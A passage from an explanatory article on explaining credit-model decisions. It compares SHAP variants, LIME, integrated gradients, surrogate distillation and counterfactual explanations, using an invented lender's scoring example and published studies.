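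For loans, Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional form. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending platform LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and changed up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test was almost certain to favor that ranking. For a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that setting it to the average produces.

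Their second experiment favoured the conditional form. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a model, and found that the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. This helps a biologist looking for the genes behind the response, because the model may have picked only one gene from a group that carries the same information. It is less useful to a refused applicant, who usually wants to know how the model reached its decision.

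Kumar and colleagues see problems with either choice. The interventional form makes the model score people who could not exist. If a credit file contains income, monthly repayments and the debt ratio, changing the income alone produces a file whose numbers contradict each other. The model was not trained on such files, so its output may be arbitrary, but that output still enters the explanation. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates.

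The conditional form avoids combinations of features that no real person could have, but its scores depend on which features the analyst lists. In the example of the two districts, dropping the district from the list changes income's share from −5 to −10. Keeping the district and adding another feature that tracks income perfectly would shrink the share to about −3.3. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness auditors of effectively the same model could therefore report different numbers for a sensitive feature, depending on whether they also listed a feature that duplicates it.

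### LIME: a straight line fitted nearby

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a year older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model that accepts queries. It works in four steps:

1. Perturb the person's file to make many altered copies, often several thousand.
2. Query the model with each copy and record the output.
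3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off.
4. Fit a linear formula with only a few features to the copies, so that the weighted sum of its squared errors is as small as possible. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME estimates how the output tends to change with each feature among files close to the one being explained. The estimate depends on what counts as close. If five copies of the invented applicant's file have debt ratios between 46 and 54, all of them incur the extra penalty, and the fitted line falls by 0.5 points for each point of debt ratio. If the ratios are instead 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, with equal weights, the line falls by 0.8 points, because two of the copies escape the penalty. Neither slope describes the jump at 40, because a straight line can't represent a jump.

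Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is strongly curved even close to the person. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the copies and showing users the result, which would be good practice for any lender that uses LIME. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues against overlooking this and other sources of uncertainty in the fitting. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, gave LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4, though these scores are expert judgements from the literature, not measurements.

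LIME has helped find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave large weights to words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer who sees this knows not to rely on the accuracy figure for messages from other sources. The developer doesn't need exact weights to find this fault, but an applicant deciding how to respond to a refusal might need them.

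SHAP and LIME are more closely related than they seem. Lundberg and Lee proved that if LIME's altered copies of an input switch features between present and absent, one particular set of weights on those copies makes the fitted coefficients equal to the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP uses those weights. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb, and its coefficients need not add up to the model's output.

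### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

A third approach uses the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The gradient at the person's own feature values can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the input no credit even though it raised the output from 0 to 1.

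Their solution, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the person x and collects the slopes on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the person. The integral averages the slope for feature i along the line, and the formula multiplies that average by the feature's total change. The result measures how much the feature contributed as the baseline gradually turned into this person. If F is continuous and smooth almost everywhere, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the person and the baseline, a property called completeness.

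The invented credit model has a jump, so the method's attributions don't add up to the full difference in score. Against the baseline that scores 45, income gets −2, the debt ratio −10 and the missed payment −10. These sum to −22, but the actual difference is −32. The method misses the other ten points because the model applies that penalty in a single step, which doesn't appear in any slope. An engineer could recover them by replacing the step with a steep ramp, but would then have to decide how the model treats someone with half a missed payment. If the ramp for missed payments comes early on the path, the debt ratio gets all ten points, and if it comes late, the missed payment gets them. The data cannot determine where the ramp belongs, because nobody has half a missed payment.

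A decision tree's output changes only in steps, so its slope is zero nearly everywhere. This makes integrated gradients a poor match for the tree-based models common in credit scoring. The method suits neural networks, for which Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a continuous function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the path from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each input half the credit because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

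### An attribution is not the effect of a change

Without the missed payment, the applicant's score would have been 33, a gain of 20 points, because the extra penalty would also have disappeared. An applicant who reads "missed payment: −15" will probably conclude that the score would have been 28. The Shapley value is smaller than the actual gain because it averages that gain with the 10-point effect a missed payment has in hypothetical files with a debt ratio of 30.

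Lowering the debt ratio to the baseline's 30 would also gain 20 points. The two gains add up to 40 points, but making both changes would gain only 30, because the extra penalty can be removed only once. The two attributions of −15 sum to −30, so they match the effect of the joint change but understate the effect of either change alone.

Local slopes can be less accurate. The slope of −0.5 that LIME finds with close copies predicts that cutting the debt ratio from 50 to 40 would raise the score by 5 points. The score actually rises by 15, from 13 to 28, because the extra penalty applies only above 40. An applicant who trusted the slope might not try to lower their debt ratio.

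In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) considered a user who relies on an attribution to decide between two possibilities, such as whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. They proved that for SHAP, integrated gradients and other methods with similar axioms, no way of reading the numbers is guaranteed to beat random guessing. A positive attribution does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero does not imply that changing it would have no effect. This is partly because of completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its output at the baseline. The attributions therefore depend on how the model behaves on inputs far from the person's own. Experiments on eight standard datasets also found such errors.

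The theorem assumes that the model could be almost any function a neural network can represent. Lenders can rule out many of these functions, for instance by forcing a model never to lower a score when income rises. The user then knows from the constraint which way income can move the score, and the attribution adds nothing about that direction. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for decision trees, where SHAP values become informative once the trees have limited depth.

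For questions about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler method of making the change and running the model again. For the missed payment, this takes one query and returns 33.

### Correlated features and proxies for protected traits

If an auditor finds that age or ethnicity had zero share in a lender's decisions, that is not enough to conclude that the lender's model doesn't discriminate, because the zero may only mean that the trait was not among the inputs.

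Suppose the lender leaves ethnicity out of the model but deducts five points from people who live in the southern district, where most members of an ethnic minority live. Interventional SHAP will assign the five points to the district and nothing to ethnicity, which correctly describes the formula. But members of the minority still lose points far more often than others, because the district acts as a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnicity.

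Conditional SHAP would give ethnicity some of the credit, because ethnicity helps to predict the deduction. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for detecting hidden reliance on an excluded trait, though they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies. However, conditional SHAP credits everything that correlates with the district, such as which local bus company people use. Neither a positive share nor a zero can therefore establish whether a feature influenced the decision. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats any credit for an unused feature as misleading.

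An input can also score zero when the model does use it. The debt ratio scored zero against the second baseline because the applicant and the baseline had the same ratio. If the baseline is a person of the same age as the applicant, age will score zero however heavily the model penalises it.

To find out whether a group does worse, an auditor needs to compare outcomes between groups, and attributions for individual decisions do not contain that comparison. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined post-hoc methods against EU non-discrimination law and concluded that they are often useful but cannot be the only guarantee that a model's outcomes are fair.

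Correlation also makes rankings unstable. If two features carry nearly the same information, a training algorithm can rely on either and produce an equally accurate model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that under these conditions no ranking can order all the features, reflect each individual model and stay the same when the lender retrains. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. In their credit example, income and the debt ratio are strongly correlated, and across 20 retrainings SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half.

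Caraker and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a refusal notice naming income as the main factor is "a coin flip". Their theorem concerns the importance of features across a model as a whole, but the applicant was refused by one particular model with one set of parameters. If that model relied on income, the notice is true, even though a similar model would have relied on something else. The result does undermine wider claims, such as that income is what matters for lending at this bank. It also undermines audits for proxies, since retraining with a different random seed can reverse the finding.

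The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to below 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied. This seems sensible for describing a dataset, but it is less suitable for explaining a refusal, because the average may not match the values for the model that made the decision.

The way a lender records a feature can change its rank. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained models on census data from 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000. They replaced exact ages with age bands, retrained the model and recomputed the SHAP values. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where it had been the top feature, it frequently fell by three to five places. Grouping ethnic categories together had similar effects. Part of the change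 is genuine, because a model trained on age bands has less information about age to use. But someone reading the explanation can't tell that age became less important because of a routine decision about data formatting.

### Do Shapley values measure importance at all?

A basic test of any attribution method is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputing the highlights. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same picture as before. Their highlights apparently reflected edges in the image more than the workings of the network. Sarpong and Commey list failing such checks as a common problem of attribution methods.

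Exact Shapley values are partly protected against this failure. They must add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its baseline output, so if randomising the model changes that difference, at least one value must change too. But passing the randomisation test shows only that an explanation depends on the model, and an explanation can do that and still be badly misleading.

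Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that SHAP values mislead even when the software computes them perfectly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes-or-no features. If the first is yes, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when it is no. For a person with yes on both, the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, yet SHAP scores it 0 and scores the second feature 0.25.

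The zero is the average of two effects that cancel out. The average output over all four combinations is 0.75, so learning that the first feature is yes raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. If the second feature is already known to be yes, the expected output is 1.25, and learning that the first is also yes lowers it by 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues report similar examples with continuous models, so the problem also occurs outside small tables. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP full marks for naming only features that influence the output, which is hard to reconcile with these examples.

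The criticism met resistance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which presented an early version of it, reports that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS rejected the paper, and points readers to the public reviews. A defender of SHAP can reply that the scores correctly divide the difference between 0.75 and 1, and were never meant to identify which features guarantee an output. Chen and colleagues made a similar argument in reply to Kumar and colleagues, that each version of the scores is meaningful for the question it answers. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not help users who read "0" as "unimportant", as most of them probably do.

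The critics have since narrowed their objection to the value function, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's rule for dividing the total. Létoffé and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and to 0 otherwise. In their example, the first feature then scores 1 and the second 0. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, scoring the overlap among the top five features from 0 to 1. The average ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to about 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris result. The comparison also cannot show which ranking is better, because the two tools measure different things.

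The invented refusal shows the difference. An income of 38 and a debt ratio of 50 guarantee a refusal, because the score would be 33 even with no missed payments. No other pair of features guarantees it if incomes can be arbitrarily high and debt ratios as low as zero. Under the corrected definition, income and the debt ratio therefore get half the credit each, and the missed payment gets zero. That zero is useful to an applicant who wonders whether removing the missed payment from the record would have been enough to get the loan, but not to one who thinks it was recorded by mistake and wants to know that it lowered the score by 20 points.

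## Model distillation, which imitates a complex model with a simple one

Model distillation imitates a whole model with a simpler surrogate, whereas feature attribution divides up one output at a time. A lender whose model combines several hundred decision trees might distil it into a single tree with seven questions and examine that tree instead. LIME also trains surrogates, but it makes a new one for each applicant.

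### Two things called distillation

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller and faster. Engineers run data through a large model, the teacher, and train a small model, the student, on the teacher's outputs. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide to the field, notes that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used the name in 2015 for training one neural network to imitate a group of them. The student takes less computation to run, but it is still a neural network that people can't interpret.

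Distillation for explanation trains the student in the same way, but the student is a kind of model that people can follow, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules, or an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. A company that has "distilled" its model may therefore have produced one that needs less computing power but is no easier to understand.

### How to train and test a surrogate

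The analyst looks for the surrogate g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ) ) + λ C(g)

Here f is the complex model and x₁ to xₙ are the cases. The function ℓ penalises differences between the two models' outputs on a case, C(g) measures the size of the surrogate g, and λ sets how much agreement the analyst will give up for a smaller surrogate. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) presents the trade-off in this form. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, minimise only the first term and put a fixed limit on the surrogate's size.

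The formula does not include real outcomes. A surrogate of a credit model therefore learns to predict which applicants the model would reject rather than which would fail to repay, and a perfect surrogate reproduces the model's errors.

The analyst first chooses a set of cases, most obviously past applications, and can add new ones by slightly changing real files. The analyst then runs the complex model on every case and fits the surrogate to its outputs. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, uses a few lines of code to fit a tree at most three questions deep to a neural network's predictions.

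The last step is to compare the two models on cases that were not used in the fitting. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of these cases in which both models give the same output. If the output is a number, such as a score, researchers usually report the typical size of the error or R², which is 1 for a perfect copy.

### The early extracted trees

Each question in a decision tree splits the training cases, so very few remain for choosing the lowest questions. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* addressed this with the TREPAN algorithm. To choose a question deep in the tree, TREPAN generates random cases that fit all the earlier answers and has the neural network it is imitating classify them, so that every choice is based on at least 1,000 cases. It first extends the tree where many cases arrive and the tree often disagrees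 with the network, and it stops at 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees from the data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of extracted tree | Fidelity of extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts gene activity) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
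| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, probably because the network could label as many cases as the algorithm needed. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, the extracted trees averaged 10 questions and the C4.5 trees averaged 155, although TREPAN's questions can be compound, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.

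The promoter row shows why accuracy and fidelity need separate columns. The extracted tree was only 3 points less accurate than the network, yet it disagreed with the network on 14% of cases. With only two possible answers, the tree must have been right and the network wrong in nearly 6% of cases. Those cases count toward the tree's accuracy, but they are errors when the tree is used to explain the network.

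### What 94% fidelity can leave out

Suppose 100 people apply to the invented lender. Its model approves 76 of the 80 who have no missed payment and refuses 18 of the 20 who have one. The 100 applicants fall into six groups, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

| Applicants | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 45 | Approved |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 55 | Approved |
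| 4 | 38 | 50 | 0 | 33 | Refused |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 55 | Approved |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 1 | 35 | Refused |
| 14 | 38 | 50 | 1 | 13 | Refused |

The rule "refuse if a payment was missed" matches the model for 76 + 18 = 94 people, so its fidelity is 94%. That makes it quite a good summary of how this lender behaves. But the 22 people the model refused are the ones who need a reason, and the rule matches the model for only 18 of them, or 82%. The other 4 have no missed payments, so the rule would have approved them and can't explain why they were refused.

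The overall fidelity figure overstates how well the rule imitates the model because most people get the loan. A rule that approved everyone would have a fidelity of 78% but explain nothing about how the model decides. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes calculating fidelity separately for each outcome as a simple remedy for unbalanced data. A lender that quotes one overall figure should at least add the figure for refusals.

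Average fidelity can also hide lower fidelity for particular groups of people. The rule matches the model for only 2 of the 6 applicants with a debt ratio of 50 and no missed payment. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested local and global methods for such gaps by sex and race, using data on incomes, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. Retraining the surrogates with more weight on the neglected groups narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

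A surrogate can mislead someone who uses it to check a model for discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the gap between two groups' approval rates can differ between the surrogate and the model, by an amount equal to the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. If the surrogate wrongly approves more people from the group that the model treats worse, it will make the model look fairer than it is.

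Even where the rule matches the model, the reason it gives can be misleading. The applicant from the earlier sections is one of the 14 in the last row. The rule attributes their refusal to the missed payment, but the 4 people in the third row, who have the same income and debt ratio and no missed payment, were also refused.

### A perfect match on the wrong cases

A longer rule refuses anyone with an income below 50 who has either a missed payment or a debt ratio above 40. It matches the model's decisions for all 100 applicants, but it still doesn't describe how the model works, because the model's formula adds and subtracts points rather than checking conditions, and has no threshold at an income of 50.

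The difference appears when someone unusual applies. A person with an income of 20, a debt ratio of 10 and no missed payments scores 35, so the model refuses them and the rule approves them. Someone with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 50 and one missed payment also scores 35, and the model and the rule disagree in the same way. Nobody like either of them was among the 100, so no fidelity test on those 100 could have revealed the problem. An analyst who can query the model could have found it by testing more varied, made-up cases.

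Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, used Californian housing data to test how well a linear surrogate imitates a neural network outside the network's training range. The network was trained only on the middle 80% of the income range, where the surrogate matched it with an R² of about 0.65. R² fell to 0.29 for the lowest tenth of incomes but stayed near 0.65 for the highest tenth, so the decline was hard to predict from the surrogate alone. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends telling users where a global surrogate is unreliable, which for a lender would often mean among the poorest applicants or those with the shortest credit histories.

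### Equal fidelity, different reasons

The rule "refuse if the debt ratio exceeds 40" also has a fidelity of 94% on the 100 applicants. It wrongly predicts refusal for the second group in the table, whom the model approves, and approval for the fifth, whom the model refuses. For the applicant in the last row, one rule gives the missed payment as the reason and the other gives the debt ratio. Despite having the same fidelity, the two rules predict different decisions for 12 of the 100 applicants. A lender with an interest in the result could pick whichever rule sounds better.

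Chance can determine which simple model is produced, even when no one has an interest in the outcome. Zhou, Xu and Hooker trained a random forest on 961 breast lesions and kept it fixed. They then drew 1,000 artificial cases, fitted a three-level tree to the forest's outputs, and repeated this 100 times. The most common tree structure appeared in only 44 of the 100 runs, and in only 11 on a second breast cancer dataset. These results are consistent with Sovrano and colleagues' rating of surrogate trees as 1 out of 5 for stability.

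More queries help, and Zhou and colleagues estimate how many it takes to separate two competing surrogates:

n > 2 z² σ² / d²

Here, d is the difference between the two surrogates' average penalties, σ measures how much that difference varies from case to case, and z depends on how sure the analyst wants to be. Halving d quadruples the number of cases needed. With up to 100,000 cases per run, the same tree came first in all 100 runs on the first dataset and in 94 on the second. In an earlier simulation in *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) allowed up to a million artificial cases for a single question before every run produced the same tree. They warn that many published surrogates may reflect the sampled cases more than the model.

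A reproducible tree can still be a poor guide to the model's reasons. If two trees imitate the model almost equally well, a procedure that queries the model enough times will select the slightly better one every time. The reader then sees a stable explanation and never learns that another tree fit almost as well. Showing both would be more informative.

Researchers usually cannot check whether a surrogate found the real rule, because they don't know what that rule is. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, solved this by planting rules in five language models. One rule made a model write several paragraphs if the topic was uncommon and had at least moderately positive associations. Sovrano scored the topics and answers numerically, then tried to recover the rules with two methods. RuleFit collects rules from many decision trees and keeps the most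 predictive. RuleSHAP, a new variant, favours features with high SHAP values.

The top-ranked rules of both methods identified the affected topics about equally well, with median scores of 0.75 for RuleFit and 0.76 for RuleSHAP, where 1 is perfect. But RuleFit's top rule exactly matched the planted one only 31% of the time, compared with 57% for RuleSHAP. Exact matching is strict because it rejects rules that have the same effect but different wording. Even so, the fidelity scores barely reflected this difference between the methods. RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, far too many for anyone to read as a whole.

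In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 surrogate and rule-extraction methods on 11 simulations and 67 real datasets. They measured agreement with the forest's predictions separately from agreement about which variables to use, and different methods did best on each. For classification, inTrees, which selects rules from the forest's branches, did best overall on the real datasets. In the simulations, picking the forest's most typical tree most closely matched the forest's use of variables, but that tree can be deep and hard to read. They conclude that agreement on predictions is not enough to explain a forest.

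### Distillation as an audit tool

Outsiders auditing a company's scores often can't query the model that produced them. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes an audit for this situation that needs only a set of past cases with their features, scores and actual outcomes. The auditor trains one additive model to imitate the scores and another to predict the outcomes. Both models add up a separate curve for each feature, which makes them much easier to compare than two decision trees. For each feature, the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's to see where the scores treat that feature differently from what the outcomes support.

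Tan and colleagues first tested imitation on models whose inputs they knew. One was a simple score for weapon possession in New York police stops, which gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. Using data from 126,457 stops, the imitation model recovered those points and gave zero to everything else. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. Tan and colleagues supplied 16 features, including 8 that the police said they did not use, among them race and sex. The imitation model gave weight to the 8 features that the police said they used and none to the rest.

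They then turned to two models whose workings they did not know:

- Lending Club, an online lending platform. In loans from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, than it did later. The platform's scores showed the same pattern much more weakly, perhaps because it updated its model slowly.
- COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The imitation and the outcomes agreed about the effect of prior offences. But the scores rated Black defendants and women as riskier than the outcomes supported, and white defendants and men as less risky. They also gave low risk to 18- and 19-year-olds, for whom the recorded risk seemed highest.

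The COMPAS findings are the most alarming but also the least reliable. No imitation, not even a random forest, had a typical error clearly below 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, so the auditors were interpreting a poor copy. They suspected that their data lacked some of the features COMPAS uses, and tested this by comparing the errors of two models, one predicting the score and the other the outcome. If a missing feature affects both, the two models should tend to be wrong about the same people. Their errors were weakly correlated for COMPAS, at about 0.1, and uncorrelated for Lending Club.

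A missing feature that correlates with race could make race look important in the imitation. Tan and colleagues also include protected features on purpose, to pick up bias that works through proxies, so a weight on race does not show that the company entered race into its model. They acknowledge that the outcomes can also be biased. The audit produces a list of specific discrepancies that the company should have to account for, including ones that nobody had thought to look for, which is an advantage over tests that start with one or two suspected features.

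### Should the surrogate replace the model?

If a simple model is close enough to the complex one to explain its decisions, the lender could let the simple model make them, and the explanation would then be exact. If it isn't close enough for that, an applicant may reasonably ask why it should count as the reason for a decision. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, agree, and describe post-hoc explanations as "insincere-by-design". They accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, but think it better to face that tradeoff openly.

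The argument is strong, and replacing the complex model with the simple one also removes the instability problem. As Zhou and colleagues point out in *Approximation Trees*, a tree that makes the decisions describes them accurately even if chance partly determined its shape.

But fidelity doesn't show whether a lender should replace the complex model with the simple one. In the invented example, the missed-payment rule would approve 4 people whom the model refuses and refuse 2 whom it approves. Whether that is an improvement depends on which of those 6 people would repay. In Craven and Shavlik's four tasks, using the extracted tree instead of the network would have lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 3 points. In the Lending Club data, Tan and colleagues' additive model ranked borrowers by risk of default about as well as a random forest did, which suggests that a lender with such data may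 not need the complex model.

A distilled model is not always the best simple model available. Using data on medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh trained a linear surrogate that copied a neural network with an R² of 0.92. The surrogate predicted the real costs with an R² of 0.67, while a linear model trained directly on them reached 0.78. Craven and Shavlik found the opposite with decision trees, so a lender should train both kinds of model and compare them on real repayments. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) proposes using the complex model only to choose features. The lender ranks the features with a tool such as SHAP, keeps the top 10 or 20 and trains a transparent model on those. The ranking may be unstable if the features are correlated, but this does less harm here because people can read the final model, which makes the decisions.

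A simple model that imitates a complex one is readable only if it stays small. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that rule lists, trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow, and derives compact rules from financial models that were already interpretable. Exact surrogates, which match a model on every possible input, have the same problem because an exact copy may not be short. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a compromise in which readable rules decide some cases and a complex model decides the rest. People whose cases go to the complex model still face a black box, and in lending they might well be the borderline applicants who most want an explanation.

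Replacing a model also does not explain its past refusals, because those explanations have to describe the model that made the decisions. Only the company that owns a model can replace it. The auditors of COMPAS could not, and an imperfect imitation was the best evidence they could get of how it worked.

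## Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would reverse the decision

A lender might explain a refusal with a counterfactual, for example that a hypothetical applicant would have received the loan with an income of 65,000 euros. The lender can easily check this by running the model once on the application with that income, without choosing a baseline or training a surrogate model. But any refusal has many true counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which ones the applicant sees.

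### The original proposal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to the people affected. David Martens and Foster Provost had earlier used a similar idea to explain document classifiers, finding words whose removal would change a document's label. Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR contained a binding right to an explanation, but the three still wanted companies to offer counterfactuals for both favourable decisions and refusals, whether or not a person had taken part in the decision.

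Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement with a fixed form: the model returned a score because certain features had certain values, and if those features had had other values, with all the rest unchanged, it would have returned a different score. Ideally the values change as little as possible, an idea they take from the "closest possible world" in philosophy.

Wachter and colleagues give three purposes for a counterfactual explanation: to help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one later. It helps people contest a decision mainly by showing them which data to check. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but a company may hold thousands of records about someone. If the counterfactual mentions income, the person can check that figure first. For later decisions, the counterfactual sets a target, and Wachter and colleagues suggest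 that a lender could even promise the loan by contract to anyone who reaches it within an agreed time.

### How to find the nearest change

The search for a counterfactual keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the person's file:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ:  λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, x′ the changed one, f the model and y′ the desired output. The first term penalises distance between the model's output and y′, and the second penalises distance between x′ and x. The algorithm raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

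For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to the individual features, each divided by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. A sum of changes like this is called a Manhattan distance. Minimizing it tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanations are short.

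The counterfactual depends heavily on how the method measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an ordinary squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. After they rescaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. With the Manhattan distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

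For the Black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, so the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

The suggested formula fails for missed payments at most lenders. If more than half of a lender's customers have no missed payments, the median and the median deviation are both zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The lender then has to decide how large a change one missed payment is.

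### Five ways to approve the same applicant

The invented applicant has an income of 38, a debt ratio of 50 and one missed payment. The table lists five changes that would each bring the score to exactly 40. Removing the missed payment counts as a distance of 1 in every column, but the columns differ in how large a change in income or debt ratio counts as 1.

| Changed file | €10,000 or 10 points | €30,000 or 10 points | €10,000 or 30 points |
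|---|---|---|---|
| Income 65 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Debt ratio 16 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| No missed payment, debt ratio 36 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| No missed payment, income 45 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Income 50, debt ratio 40 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The nearest file is different in each column. It has no missed payment and an income of 45 in the left column, an income of 65 in the middle one, and a debt ratio of 16 in the right one. Customer data might give a reason to choose one of these scales, but the spread of incomes across all customers is a poor measure of how hard it would be for this applicant to get a pay rise.

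The lender also decides which features may change, and that choice can produce every row of the table from the left column alone. If past payments are fixed, the nearest file has an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 40. If income is fixed instead, the nearest file has no missed payment and a debt ratio of 36. If only income may change, the nearest file has an income of 65, and if only the debt ratio may change, it has a debt ratio of 16.

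Whoever sets the distance measure and the list of changeable features decides what the applicant learns. Suppose the lender prefers explanations with a single change, which make for a clear letter. The letter will then mention income or the debt ratio but never the missed payment, because removing the missed payment alone raises the score only to 33, which is too low for approval. Yet the missed payment lowered this applicant's score by 20 points, and if the lender recorded it by mistake, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it. A lender that does not want to defend the extra penalty can also leave it out this way without writing anything false.

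### True of the model, not necessarily of the world

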